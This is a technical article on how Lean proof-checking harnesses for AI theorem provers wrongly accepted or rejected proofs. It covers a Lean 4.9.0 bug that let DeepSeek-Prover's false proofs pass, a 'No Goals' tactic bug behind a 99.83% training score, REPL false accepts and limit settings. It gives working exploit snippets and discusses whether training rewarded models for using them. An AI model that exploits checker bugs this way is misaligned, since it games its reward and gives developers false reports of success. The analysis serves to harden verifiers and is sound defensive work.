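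Testing with the wrong version of Lean could also have misled the group. Xu once ran the miniF2F file and saw the `sorry` warning, but Zhu noticed an unrelated package in the output and concluded that Xu was probably not using Lean 4.9.0. Reproducing a false accept requires the exact version of Lean that produced it, since a newer one may reject the proof.

### How two faults canceled each other's messages

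Kim Morrison shortened Zhu's example so that it no longer needed Mathlib. In Lean 4.9.0, this file produced no errors or warnings:

```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

Like `Type*` in the Lean 4.19 example, `Type _` introduces an unspecified universe level, which Lean turns into a parameter called `u_1`. A theorem may use only level parameters that appear in its statement or that the user has declared, so Lean should report an error.

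The third line inserts a synthetic `sorry`. Because code that inserts one is supposed to log an error first, Lean also hides later error messages that contain it, since they are usually just consequences of the first error. According to Zhu, the two lines interact as follows:

1. `apply?` finds no lemma that proves `False`. It closes the goal with a synthetic `sorry` and logs its suggestions, but no error.
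2. The elaborator checks the proof for undeclared universe levels, finds `u_1` and raises an error.
3. The text of this error includes the expression with the synthetic `sorry`. Lean therefore assumes that the user has already seen an earlier error, and hides this one.
4. The hidden error still stops the elaboration of the theorem. Lean doesn't send `f` to the kernel or add it to the environment. It would normally log the `sorry` warning while adding the theorem, so that warning is missing too.

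Zhu tested this explanation by replacing `apply?` with a synthetic `sorry` written by hand, and Lean again reported nothing. When he changed the placeholder to an ordinary one, the universe error appeared. Either fault alone therefore produces a message in Lean 4.9.0:

| Content of the proof | What Lean 4.9.0 reports |
|---|---|
| `apply?` alone | A warning about `sorry` |
| An undeclared universe level and an ordinary `sorry` | The universe error |
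| An undeclared universe level and `apply?` | Only the suggestions from `apply?` |

This also explains the use of cardinals. In Mathlib every cardinal belongs to a universe, and writing `Cardinal.toNat n` for a natural number *n* converts *n* to a cardinal at an unspecified universe level. The conversion was mathematically unnecessary, but it caused the universe error that kept the theorem and its `sorry` warning from appearing. In Jiang's thread, the user RexWang gave a short example of the same kind, in which replacing `apply?` with `sorry` brought the error back.

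The thread identified three false proofs, but the evidence for them is uneven:

| Problem | Likely source of the universe level | Result in Lean 4.9.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2005 A4 | `Cardinal.toNat` | No errors or warnings |
| Putnam 2007 B4 | `Cardinal.natCast_inj` | Does not compile as printed |
| miniF2F, product and sum of *n* numbers | `Type*` | Warnings about tactics that never run, but none about `sorry` |

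Zhu could not reproduce the 2007 case because the printed proof has an indentation error, which DeepSeek may have introduced when typesetting the paper. Monticone also found an error in the step just before `apply?`. The proof is certainly incomplete, but the view that the same bug let it pass is based on its resemblance to the 2005 proof.

### Which checks a missing theorem passes

Zhu ran the usual checks on the minimal example. The editor showed no errors or warnings, and `lake build` succeeded even with `--wfail`, which makes a build fail on any warning. The message log contained only suggestions, so even a check that rejected files with any error or warning would have accepted this one.

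More surprisingly, lean4checker also found no fault, although many people in the discussion regarded it as the most reliable check available. It had nothing to reject because `f` was not in the compiled file. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025), a summary for DeepSeek's developers, still recommends running lean4checker because it can catch other errors.

By contrast, any command that refers to the theorem by name reveals the problem:

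| Check on Lean 4.9.0 | Result for the false theorem |
|---|---|
| Messages in the editor or REPL | No errors or warnings |
| `lake build --wfail` | Success |
| lean4checker | Success |
| `#print axioms f` | Unknown constant |
| Using `f` in another proof | Unknown identifier |
| Comparison with a reference file | Declaration not found |

Morrison made the last of these checks with an autograder that Rob Lewis wrote for marking students' Lean homework. It looks for each required theorem in the submission and examines its proof. On Lean 4.9.0, it reported that the theorem was missing. On Lean 4.15.0, which does add the theorem, it reported that the proof contained `sorry`.

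People run the axiom check to find `sorryAx`, but it works here because, as Rute pointed out, the command would have reported that the theorem did not exist. The harness has to treat that error as a failure, since a harness that only searches the output for `sorryAx` will accept the proof.

### The two fixes

Lean's developers had already fixed the original problem, apparently without knowing about it. Zhu traced the fix to change 5402, which postponed the check for undeclared universe levels and let elaboration continue after such an error, so that Lean adds the theorem and logs the `sorry` warning. Lean (2024) lists the change under improvements to elaboration in its November 2024 announcement of version 4.13.0, about half a year before DeepSeek's paper. Lean's release notes describe it as a way to place universe errors closer to the code that causes them. Prover developers could not have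 learned from either description that their reward was at risk.

DeepSeek was still using Lean 4.9.0 because Ren and colleagues had kept the testing environment of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Keeping a Lean version fixed avoids upgrades that rename library theorems and break old proofs, but it also leaves bugs in the harness that others have already fixed, knowingly or not.

On May 3, Zhu found a variant that still worked in the current stable version of Lean:

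```lean
partial def g :
  have : False := by apply?
  False := g
```

The keyword `partial` lets a function call itself without a proof that it terminates. Lean should have reported that `g` is not a function and warned about `sorry`, but it did neither. Zhu filed the problem as issue 8212. Two days later, Morrison announced that change 8231 had fixed it and would be included in version 4.20.0-rc3, a test release.

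The pattern in DeepSeek's proofs stopped working with version 4.13.0, and only the variant kept working until 4.20.0-rc3. Some later accounts combine the two repairs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, for example, describe a single `apply?` bug in versions before 4.20.0 and link it to the universe mismatch. The earlier date matters more for auditing old training runs, because the variant is a separate definition with `apply?` in its type, and a model could not use it in that form inside the proof of a given theorem. The variant would help only if the harness accepted any file without errors, whether or not the file contained the theorem.

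The same paper lists this bug among the problems that the checker comparator does not solve, on the grounds that the bug operated below the level of tactics. That seems too pessimistic about checkers in general, since Lewis's autograder caught the false theorem just by looking for its name.

### Who should have caught it

In Zhu's thread, Morrison called the problem a user-interface bug. It was a bad one, because Lean accepted text that appeared to prove `False`, but it did not make Lean's logic unsound, since nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else. Morrison compared it to a macro that redefines `theorem` to do nothing, which also lets a file claim to prove `False` without an error. In Morrison's view, an AI pipeline or autograder is responsible for verifying that the theorem is in the environment. In Jiang's thread, Patrick Massot likewise said the main fault lay in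 a pipeline that did not check whether the kernel had accepted the proof.

Rute replied that Lean had to provide a robust, easy-to-use checker, because otherwise people would not bother. He had believed that lean4checker was the right tool, but it had missed this case. Zhu accepted that the kernel does not distinguish the bug from Morrison's macro, but a reader can, because someone who redefines `theorem` is obviously cheating, whereas DeepSeek's proofs used ordinary tactics and passed an automated build.

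Morrison was right that the kernel was not at fault. Her advice is also practical, since looking up the theorem works whatever the reason for its absence, and a developer can add the test without waiting for a new version of Lean. But it is somewhat harsh as a judgment on DeepSeek's developers, because `apply?` had broken Lean's own rule that an error must come before a synthetic `sorry`. The autograder that Morrison recommended did not support the required setup on Lean 4.9.0 either. Lewis had to adapt an old version that day, because it required the folder layout of Gradescope, a website for marking coursework.

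The participants also disagreed about whether `apply?` should close a goal it cannot prove. Eric Wieser explained that the placeholder spares users an "unsolved goals" error on a goal they are still working on. Massot did not want to make Lean less pleasant for people in order to help AI agents, though he was open to an optional setting. Zhu thought leaving the goal open would help both people and AI agents. Leni Aniva argued that tactics should signal failure through exceptions, which the calling program has to handle, instead of messages, which it can ignore.

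Aniva also proposed a Lean option that would forbid new axioms and `sorry` in the rest of a file. Mario Carneiro pointed out that a model could learn to turn it off. Such an option would help prevent accidents like the `apply?` bug, but a harness would have to set it where the model's output could not override it.

SafeVerify's developer, who posts as GasStationManager, replied to Rute's list by arguing that any model trained with reinforcement learning will use an exploit once it finds one, because the exploit earns the same reward as a correct proof. A careful axiom check would have caught this exploit but might miss others. He therefore advised laboratories to use the safest available proof checking during training, even if it is slower, because by the time they fix a flaw later, they will have used much of their computing budget.

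### Did training reinforce the pattern?

The harness accepted false proofs when DeepSeek evaluated its models, but it is less clear whether it also rewarded them during training and so taught the 7B model to write them. Huajian Xin presumed that V2 used V1.5's message-based verifier, but he had left before his colleagues finished the project and did not know the details. If the training harness did use that verifier with Lean 4.9.0, every proof of this kind would have received the full reward.

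The model's behavior is consistent with training having reinforced the exploit. Ren and colleagues often found a detour through `Cardinal.toNat` in the 7B model's proofs. The detour has no mathematical purpose, but it produced the universe error that the `apply?` exploit needed. Zhu first attributed the combination to chance but came to think that the model had discovered the exploit. V1.5 ran on the same version of Lean and could have used the same exploit, but Xin had seen no `apply?` in its proofs, so the pattern apparently arose later.

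Rute objected in Jiang's thread that `apply?` can close any goal, so a model that had learned the trick should have used it everywhere, but only one of the 439 released miniF2F solutions contained it. Aniva suggested that DeepSeek had not trained the model long enough for the trick to take over. Rare use of the trick could also explain both observations. If a model writes a working exploit in one attempt out of a thousand, at least one of 1,024 independent attempts at a problem would succeed about 64% of the time, which is enough to raise a benchmark score noticeably. In a group of 32 attempts, the number DeepSeek used for each theorem in reinforcement learning, an exploit would appear only about 3% of the time. The released miniF2F solutions are also a poor sample for estimating how often the 7B model used the trick, since they mostly show what the larger system could solve.

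How the model might have learned the pattern is also uncertain. The paper credited reinforcement learning, but it says that stage improved the chain-of-thought mode, and the unusual PutnamBench result came from the non-chain-of-thought mode. DeepSeek had trained that mode through expert iteration, so a few false proofs in the training data could have been enough to teach the pattern. However, the 671B model also learned from expert-iteration data, and the paper reports no `Cardinal.toNat` in its proofs. The 7B model started from a different base model, V1.5's, and went through its own reinforcement learning, and either difference could matter.

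The false miniF2F proof is the best evidence that the bug affected training. The proof is for a problem in the half of the benchmark that DeepSeek used for training, where the developers broke hard problems into subgoals and collected the proofs they found. The original paper attributes all 18 solutions in this proof's category to that process. If the table is accurate, the harness accepted the proof during training, and the published procedure would have added it to the data for the next round.

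It is not known which model wrote the false proof. DeepSeek revised the paper in July 2025 and acknowledged that the 7B model had used the bug on several PutnamBench problems, but still reported no such behavior in the 671B model. The revised table listed 17 solutions in the category instead of 18, and the false proof was gone from the released files. In Jiang's thread, GasStationManager took this as support for the idea that the 671B model had written the proof, since the table's title names that model. But a smaller 7B prover had worked on the subgoals during training, so it could have written the proof instead. The 671B model's 49 PutnamBench solutions all passed a separate recheck with SafeVerify, which suggests that the bug contributed little to that model's main result.

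A steady rise in `apply?` among the rewarded proofs from one stage of training to the next would suggest that training reinforced its use, while a constant low rate would suggest that the model had picked it up from earlier training data. Only DeepSeek could produce these counts, and Xin did not expect the company to say much more.

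## Checking proofs in a session that stays open

DeepSeek's false proofs were complete files, but provers that work in tactic mode keep a session open while they search. Such a session can accept a proof that Lean would reject in a file, or reject one that Lean would accept.

### Why Lean stays open

Part of the reason for keeping a session open is speed. The system in *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* saved about 10 seconds per check by reusing the loaded library. It sampled tactics about 1,500 times in an average attempt at a problem, so reloading Mathlib for each one would have added about four hours per attempt. In *AXLE*'s comparison of 5,000 proofs, the median check took 5.14 seconds with a new Lean process and 0.75 seconds with the Kimina server's pool of running REPLs.

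Tree search also needs the intermediate states. Harmonic's *Running Lean at Scale* describes the REPL service used by the prover Aristotle. The service can export a state from one Lean process and import it into another, so many machines can explore different branches of one proof. During the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it ran Lean on nearly 500,000 CPUs at once.

Seeing the goals can help a model considerably. In *LeanTree*, Kripner, Šustr and Straka (2025) gave the language model Llemma-7B ten attempts at each miniF2F test problem, with up to 25 tactics per attempt. It solved 18.4% of the problems when it saw the goals after each tactic, 5.3% when it wrote one tactic at a time without seeing them, and 9.6% when it wrote whole proofs at once.

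### An empty goal list is not a proof

In Lean, an unfinished proof is a term with holes, called metavariables. At first the whole proof is one hole, whose type is the theorem. A tactic fills a hole with a term that may contain new holes, and the open goals are the holes that still need filling. When no goals are left, the proof should be complete.

A buggy tactic may fill a hole with a term of the wrong type, or create a hole without adding it to the list of unfilled holes. In both cases the list can become empty although the whole term is not a proof.

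A proof can also refer to itself, because Lean makes the theorem's name available inside the proof during elaboration. Recursive proofs need this to call themselves on smaller cases. For `swap_sum`, the step `exact swap_sum a b` would therefore close the goal. Lean rejects this when it processes the whole declaration, since the recursion never ends, but a harness that stops when the goal list is empty skips that check. This risk follows from how Lean handles recursion, while the two documented cases below involve an unfinished term and an ill-typed one.

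The unfinished term comes from the old version of the Lean REPL, before its tactic mode had a kernel check. Kripner and colleagues describe what this gap did in practice: their prover found 12 incorrect proofs of miniF2F validation problems that passed in tactic mode. That half of the benchmark has 244 problems, so the false accepts could have raised a reported score by almost five percentage points if each belonged to a different problem. They give one example:

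```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_422 (x : ℝ) (σ : Equiv ℝ ℝ)
    (h₀ : ∀ x, σ.1 x = 5 * x - 12)
    (h₁ : σ.1 (x + 1) = σ.2 x) : x = 47 / 24 := by
  rw [h₀] at h₁
  by_contra! h
  apply h.symm
  simpa using h _
```

The theorem is true. Here σ is the function 5*x* − 12, and the hypothesis `h₁` is that its value at *x* + 1 equals the value of its inverse at *x*. A little algebra gives *x* = 47/24, but the proof never does it. Instead, `by_contra! h` assumes that *x* is not 47/24. In Lean, this assumption is a function that turns any proof of *x* = 47/24 into a contradiction. The last line applies the function to an underscore, which leaves Lean to infer the argument, and uses the resulting contradiction to close the goal. The missing argument is a proof of *x* = 47/24, which is the theorem itself.

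When Lean processes this proof as a file, it reports an error because it can't fill the placeholder, but the old tactic mode reported success. The theorem is true, so a developer who looked only for proofs of false statements would have missed this bug.

The paper describes no training on the REPL's verdicts, so search alone was apparently enough to find these proofs. A search tries many tactics and stops as soon as the goal list is empty, so it is good at finding both correct and faulty ways to empty the list. Forbidding suspicious tactics would not have helped much, because the proof above uses only ordinary ones. LeanTree bans `apply?` by default, and Kripner and colleagues prevented the model from writing `sorry` or `admit` in their experiments. They kept the false proofs out of their results by separately checking every finished proof in Lean itself.

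### Checking the term after each step

A fix to the REPL on April 10, 2025 added a type check of the full proof term after each tactic. According to Kripner and colleagues, this stopped the REPL from accepting invalid proofs but caused it to reject correct proofs that branch.

To prove a lemma `k` and then use it in tactic mode, a model usually enters `have k := sorry`. The proof term then has the form `(fun k => ?) sorry`, where `?` stands for the main argument and `sorry` for the proof of the lemma. The REPL lets the model work on the two parts separately, but a solution to one part doesn't appear in the saved state of the other. When the model finishes the lemma, the resulting state still has a hole in place of the main argument, and when it finishes the main argument, the resulting state still has `sorry` in place of the lemma's proof. No state contains the complete term, so the kernel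 check fails for the rest of the proof.

Kripner and colleagues still listed branching proofs as a problem in their paper a few months after the REPL's second repair. They don't say how many proofs the check rejected, but intermediate lemmas are so common in longer proofs that a prover working this way would probably have many of its harder proofs rejected.

LeanTree checks only what the latest tactic added. Suppose a term *t* has holes of types *G*₁ to *G*ₙ and would prove *T* once they are filled. If a tactic fills them with terms *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, LeanTree only needs to check that each *g*ᵢ has type *G*ᵢ, because the rest of *t* has already passed. A branch also no longer fails because another branch is unfinished.

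Checking only what each step adds also takes less work than rechecking the whole proof so far. If every step adds a term of the same size, rechecking everything after each of *n* steps takes 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 units of work, while checking only the additions takes *n*. For a proof of 25 steps, that is 325 units against 25.

But the argument holds only if every hole in a new term becomes a goal that a later step fills. In the proof about 47/24, the new term has the right type as long as the underscore remains open, so a type check alone would miss the fault. The software must also look for holes that are missing from the goal list. Checking individual steps also can't detect errors that concern the whole declaration, such as endless recursion or the undeclared universe levels in DeepSeek's proofs. A final check in Lean catches all of these problems.

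### How "No Goals" produced a score of 99.83%

Goals that share a hole cannot be solved separately. To prove 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity, Lean creates the goals 2 ≤ `?m` and `?m` ≤ 5, where `?m` is a number that a later tactic has to choose. Both goals must use the same number. A search that solved them independently could "prove" that 5 ≤ 2 by choosing 5 for 5 ≤ `?m` and 2 for `?m` ≤ 2. LeanTree and the search in *Aristotle* both detect such goals and keep them together.

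A tactic can make the same mistake without any tree search. Gittis (2025), in *Potential tactic bug*, reported that after many epochs of gradual progress, a model in training had suddenly reached 99.83% on miniF2F, and that all its proofs used the same bug. The example Gittis posted was a competition problem about complex numbers. Without a type annotation, its proof reads:

```lean
  exfalso
  apply lt_irrefl 2
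  apply lt_of_lt_of_le
  bound
  positivity
```

The first tactic replaces the goal with `False`, so the original problem no longer matters. The second changes the goal to 2 < 2, since a proof of that false statement would prove `False`. The third splits this into two goals, 2 < `?b` and `?b` ≤ 2, but no number `?b` satisfies both.

The tactic `bound` closed the first goal with a proof that 2 is less than ⌊2⌋ + 1, which is 3, but apparently did not set `?b` to that value. The tactic `positivity`, which proves that expressions are positive or nonnegative, then closed the second goal as 0 ≤ 2, with `?b` equal to 0. No goals remained, but the kernel reported a type mismatch because the finished term contained a proof of 2 < ⌊2⌋ + 1 where a proof of 2 < 0 was required.

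Lean's editor displayed "No Goals" at the end of the proof and the kernel error at the theorem's name, several lines above. Gittis had always checked proofs by placing the cursor after the last tactic, where the error did not appear. The post does not identify the software used for scoring during training, but Gittis wrote that the "No Goals" message "allowed my model to cheat".

The five lines never use the theorem's assumptions or its conclusion, so they could work on almost any problem, which explains the nearly perfect score. The 99.83% is probably an average over attempts, because solving a whole number of miniF2F's 488 problems, or of the 244 in either half, can't produce that percentage.

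Participants in the thread mostly discussed the tactic. Edward van de Meent suspected that `bound` had failed to settle the value of `?b`, and showed that replacing `bound` with `exact by bound` makes the proof fail, as it should. He also suggested that such tactics could raise an error when a goal contains an unsettled hole. Kevin Buzzard replied more generally that checking whether one has proved the intended theorem is a subtle problem, and pointed to SafeVerify. Gittis objected that this case was not subtle, because the kernel had rejected the proof.

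Gittis was right about that, and it makes this case easier to prevent than DeepSeek's. In DeepSeek's case, Lean 4.9.0 suppressed the error message. Here Lean reported the error, and the harness only needed to read messages from the whole declaration. Fixing `bound` would remove one exploit, but reading the kernel's result also protects against similar bugs in other tactics.

### When the session and the file disagree

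A session can also reject a correct proof because it does not reproduce the context at the theorem's place in the file. The best measurement of this comes from *LeanDojo*, in which Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) ran human-written tactic proofs from Mathlib in both lean-gym, the early REPL for Lean 3, and their own tool, also called LeanDojo. All of the proofs were correct, but lean-gym rejected 21.1% of them. LeanDojo rejected 1.4%, all of which lean-gym also rejected.

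The main cause was a small difference in how lean-gym handled namespaces, which Lean uses to group names. For example, the full name of `read` in the namespace `buffer` is `buffer.read`. Inside that namespace, `buffer.read` takes priority over other meanings of `read`. Opening the namespace from outside also lets `read` refer to `buffer.read`, but without that priority.

The original theorems were inside their namespaces, while lean-gym only opened those namespaces. In Yang and colleagues' example, the tactic `unfold read` should have expanded the definition of `buffer.read`, but in lean-gym's session `read` referred to the unrelated function `monad_reader.read`, so the tactic failed.

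Yang and colleagues warned that such errors made lean-gym's feedback too noisy for reinforcement learning. The errors were systematic, though. The same theorem would fail on every attempt that relied on the ambiguous name, so repeating the check would not help, and a model would learn to avoid a correct tactic in that part of the library.

The 21.1% figure applies to Lean 3, which Lean 4 has since replaced. LeanDojo solved the problem by inserting its own code as a tactic into the original proof, so that Lean itself set up the surrounding context. The Lean 4 REPL does much the same by processing a file that contains `sorry` and returning the proof state at the `sorry`. The file then supplies the namespaces, variables and earlier definitions, provided that the harness submits the whole file and not just the theorem.

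Copying a goal out of the session can still change it. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* gives the example of a proof that defines `b` with `let b := n / 6` and then has to show that *n* = 6*b*. If a program turns the printed goal into a separate theorem, the definition becomes `(b : ℕ := n / 6)` in the theorem's header, where `:=` only sets a default value. Because *b* can now be any natural number, the statement is false, and the proof that worked in the original file fails. The system avoids this by running its search inside Lean, where it can access the full state.

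Splitting a proof file into single steps is also difficult. Kripner and colleagues tried this for their dataset and failed to convert 23.0% of the tactic proofs in Mathlib and 4.7% of those in a collection of machine-written proofs.

To save work, Aristotle's search treats proof states as equivalent if they have the same goals, assumptions and variable names. *Aristotle* notes that `aesop`, a tactic that runs its own small proof search, can give different results on states treated as equivalent because it uses global state. The Harmonic Team found a workaround, but the paper does not describe it. Without a workaround, a search that merges such states might assemble a proof from steps that worked separately but fail when Lean runs them in order.

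### State left over from earlier checks

In a long session, one submission can affect the next if the harness always continues from the latest environment. The REPL offers some protection because each command specifies the environment it starts from. If environment 0 contains only Mathlib, a harness can check every candidate from environment 0, so no candidate can use another's definitions.

With `swap_sum`, such a harness would make two kinds of mistake. Suppose it checks 32 attempts at the theorem in sequence. Once the first attempt adds `swap_sum` to the environment, Lean rejects the later ones, including the correct ones, because the name is already taken. Now suppose one candidate states a false lemma called `helper` and "proves" it with `sorry`. Lean warns about that lemma but gives no new warning if a later candidate proves its theorem with `exact helper`, because the later proof doesn't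 contain `sorry` itself. A harness that looks only for warnings accepts the later proof, although an axiom check would still list `sorryAx`.

Options and open namespaces can cause similar trouble. Mathlib has both `Nat.sqrt`, which rounds down to a whole number, and the real square root `Real.sqrt`. If one submission opens a namespace, the short name `sqrt` may mean something different in the next submission. A correct proof could then fail, as with lean-gym, or the statement could change meaning and become easier to prove.

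*AXLE* names leftover state as a risk in systems that share a process between requests, but reports no incident. The REPL's repeated messages and Lean's reused helper lemma, both described earlier, show that information can persist where it shouldn't. Leftover declarations and options are also a plausible risk, and a harness can easily introduce them by passing the wrong environment number.

Caching a file's header (the imports and other lines at the top) can introduce another error if the cached version doesn't match the file exactly. If a server identified headers by their imports alone, two files that open different namespaces could start from the same cached state. A cache kept after a Mathlib upgrade could supply the old library. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* takes the cautious approach of reusing only `import Mathlib`, and each check can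 still open its own namespaces.

The agreement that *AXLE* found between servers on 5,000 proofs is only weak evidence that they keep different headers separate. To make the comparison fair, Axiom Math gave every file the same header, `import Mathlib`, so a server that mixed up two headers would still have returned the right verdicts.

Distributed systems can also mix up saved states. In an early version of its service, Harmonic stored each state in a file on the machine that had produced it. A later request might reach another machine that had a file with the same name, and the search would continue from the wrong state. Harmonic prevented this by including the machine's name in every reference to a state. It later removed the stored references.

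### Comparing the remedies

Harmonic's later design sends the state with each request, so any machine can apply a tactic to any state. If a machine disappears, another can repeat the request. Compression makes this practical by shrinking states to about 8% of their original size. The REPL can also type-check terms during the search, which catches some errors early. Aristotle still writes every proof it finds to a complete file and runs that file through Lean.

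LeanProbe keeps more state but relies on it less. In *LeanFlow*, Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues (2026) built it for an agent that translates mathematical papers into Lean projects. LeanProbe checks everything that precedes the theorem in the file and saves the resulting environment. It then checks each candidate proof from that environment and updates the environment only after accepting a complete declaration, so a failed attempt does not change it.

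In a small benchmark with files of five declarations, LeanProbe was roughly 9 to 14 times faster than rechecking the growing file each time. On one operating system, the total time per file fell from 36–68 seconds to 4–5 seconds. If LeanProbe wrongly accepted a lemma, that lemma would remain in the saved environment and affect later checks. However, LeanProbe's results serve only as feedback for the agent, and the work is accepted only if it passes a final build of the whole project and a search for placeholders and unapproved axioms.

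The feedback seems useful even without that authority. When Milikić and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 five projects in theoretical computer science, it completed all of them with or without LeanProbe. On four of the five, it needed fewer model calls with LeanProbe, in runs that were otherwise alike. These were single runs, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

Aniva's interface Pantograph limits what a session can build up. According to Kripner and colleagues, who have a competing tool, Pantograph lets a prover solve independent goals separately and identifies goals that share a hole. But they say it treats theorems as independent units and is not well suited to building a file in which later theorems depend on earlier definitions. This is a drawback for large projects, but when a harness checks unrelated theorems, it means less can carry over from one submission to another.

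AXLE does not use sessions. It keeps Mathlib loaded but runs each request in its own sandboxed process, so definitions, options and allocated memory do not carry over between requests. In the test reported in *AXLE*, this raised the median time to 1.05 seconds, from 0.75 on the Kimina server, but reduced the number of proofs checked per second by only about 2%. Without sessions, AXLE cannot support tree search, so it refers users who need that to tools such as Pantograph.

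| Design | What remains between checks | What decides the result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Nothing on the server, since the request carries the state | A run of the complete file | Large amounts of data to send |
| LeanProbe | The header and accepted declarations | A build of the whole project | A wrongly accepted lemma affects later feedback |
| Pantograph | Proof states for separate theorems | Whatever final check the harness adds | Awkward for files that mix definitions and theorems |
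| AXLE | The loaded library | Tests on the complete file | No tree search |

For training, the most convincing of these designs is Aristotle's, which combines a fast session with a final run of the complete file. The final run adds little computation, because a search may try thousands of tactics but only has to recheck the proofs it finds. It would have caught the 12 false proofs from LeanTree's prover and the false proofs behind the 99.83% score.

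A final check would not have helped with the 21.1% of correct proofs that lean-gym rejected, however. If the session rejects a correct step, the search abandons that branch and the proof never reaches the final check. Developers can find such errors only by entering proofs they already know to be correct, as Yang and colleagues did.

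## Setting limits and scoring checks that do not finish

A final run of the complete file must finish to show whether Lean accepts the proof. Some proofs take hours to check or need more memory than the machine has. Every harness therefore needs time and memory limits, and its developers have to decide what to record when a proof reaches one.

### What each limit counts

Lean's built-in limit counts heartbeats. Lean's reference manual defines the heartbeat count as the number of small memory allocations in a thread. A slow computer makes the same allocations as a fast one, so both should stop at the same point in a proof. Users set the limit with the option `maxHeartbeats`. According to Lean's documentation, this option is measured in thousands of heartbeats, so the default of 200,000 allows about 200 million allocations.

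In *let's not crank maxHeartbeats as low as possible*, Morrison (2023) asked Mathlib's contributors not to set the heartbeat limit just above what a proof needs, because a small change earlier in the library can push the proof over it. Kyle Miller added that Lean counts heartbeats separately for each thread, so a measurement may miss work on another thread.

Lean may not apply the limit that developers choose. *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases?* (Robert, 2025) describes a definition that failed at 200,000 heartbeats, although the command line allowed 1 million and the file allowed 1 billion.

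A heartbeat limit can change what a proof does as well as whether it finishes. The command `try` runs a tactic and continues if the tactic fails. In older versions of Lean, `try` could hide the error when a simplification step ran out of heartbeats, and the rest of the proof then continued from a different goal than if the step had finished. Change 11490 fixed this, and according to Lean's release notes, proofs using the search tactic `aesop` were especially affected.

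The option `maxRecDepth` limits how deeply Lean's internal calls may nest, so that Lean can stop with an error before it exhausts the stack, the memory reserved for those calls. This limit doesn't depend on the machine's speed either, but it does depend on the Lean version. RexWang, a participant in Jiang's thread, moved DeepSeek's released miniF2F solutions from Lean 4.9.0 to 4.19.0, and 73 of them failed, most because they relied on names that had changed. Raising the recursion limit repaired seven, and some of the others overflowed the stack.

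Clock time depends on the processor and on what else the machine is doing. A proof's memory use is more stable, but the memory available to it varies. When memory runs out, the operating system may kill Lean. It may instead move data to disk, which can slow Lean so much that the check hits the clock limit and the memory problem looks like a timeout.

The number of parallel processes affects both time and memory. *AXLE* reports that when its service was tested on a machine with eight processor cores, the median check took 1.05 seconds with eight requests at once and 4.68 seconds with 16, while the number of proofs checked per second stayed the same. The time limit was 150 seconds, so the verdicts did not change. With a limit of 4.7 seconds, about half of the checks would have timed out with 16 requests at once.

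In the experiments for *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, researchers at EPFL ran 64 Lean workers in parallel. Going from 32 to 64 workers had raised throughput by 15%, but going to 96 added less than 1%. Some of their machines had 1,008 GiB of memory, or just under 16 GiB per worker. That is enough for most proofs, but not for one of DeepSeek's, described below.

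| Limit | Same result on every machine? | What can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | Nearly | Lean and Mathlib versions, work on other threads |
| Recursion depth | Nearly | Lean and Mathlib versions |
| Clock time | No | Processor, load, number of parallel checks |
| Memory | No | Installed memory, other processes, Lean version |
| Process count | No direct effect on a proof | Changes the time and memory each check gets |

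Setting a limit therefore also means fixing the Lean version. The EPFL researchers checked 23,092 proof attempts under both Lean 4.9.0-rc1 and 4.15.0. The verdict changed for 259 of them, 247 of which passed under the older version and failed under the newer one. Limits are only one possible reason for these changes.

### Turning the heartbeat limit off

The line `set_option maxHeartbeats 0` removes the heartbeat limit. DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof began with it, and so did at least one of the correct solutions.

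There are good reasons to raise the limit for a prover. In Morrison's thread, Mario Carneiro described a raised limit as a sign that a proof may need rewriting. This matters in a library that people have to maintain and recompile, but a prover's developers mostly want to know whether a proof is correct, even if it is slow.

Without a heartbeat limit, Lean continues until the proof succeeds or fails, memory runs out, or another program stops it. The clock limit then usually determines whether a slow proof passes, so the verdict depends on the hardware and its load. Xin and colleagues allowed 300 seconds per proof when they evaluated DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. A proof that needs 250 seconds on an idle machine would pass under that limit, but it could fail on a machine running too many checks at once.

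Using both a heartbeat limit and a clock limit makes verdicts easier to reproduce. When the EPFL researchers collected labeled proofs, they allowed 800,000 heartbeats and 180 seconds per command. If proofs normally reach the heartbeat limit first, most slow proofs stop at the same point on every machine. To set this up, developers can measure how long their slowest machine takes to reach the heartbeat limit under full load, and set the clock limit above that time.

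The clock limit is still necessary, because a computation that allocates little memory can run for a long time without using many heartbeats. If the model writes the whole file, it can also set the heartbeat limit to zero, which disables it. A setting in the file normally overrides one on the command line, so a harness that relies on heartbeats has to remove or reject lines that change the limit.

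### Two correct proofs that did not always pass

Two of DeepSeek's released miniF2F solutions show how correct proofs can fail. Participants in Jiang's thread found both while looking for more false proofs like the one with `apply?`.

The problem `mathd_numbertheory_221` asks how many positive integers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes from 2 to 31, so the answer is 11. One step of DeepSeek's proof uses `rfl`, which makes Lean prove the result by computation. Under Lean 4.9.0, this took minutes and about 17.8 GB of memory.

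The check did not finish on Deming Xu's laptop, which had 16 GB of memory. GasStationManager had the same trouble when running SafeVerify on the released solutions overnight. On a rented machine with more memory, the proof compiled and passed SafeVerify, with only the three standard axioms. RexWang found that the proof was fast and needed little memory in tactic mode under Lean 4.19.0. The result of checking this proof therefore depended on both the machine and the software. It may also have varied on one laptop, since an earlier overnight build by Xu had apparently completed the file.

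The second proof, `numbertheory_sumkmulnckeqnmul2pownm1`, proves that the sum of *k* times "*n* choose *k*" over all *k* equals *n* · 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Xu had commented out the line `set_option maxHeartbeats 0` while browsing the files, which restored the default limit. The simplification tactic `simp` then failed at 200,000 heartbeats. With the original setting, the proof passed GasStationManager's check. The limit counts allocations, so more memory or a faster processor would not have helped.

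Both failures looked like those of incorrect proofs. Lean reported the heartbeat timeout as an error and exited with code 1, as it does for a wrong proof. Only the message text, which included "(deterministic) timeout", showed that it was a timeout. That phrase came after a line saying that `simp` had failed, so a harness that read only the first line would have missed it.

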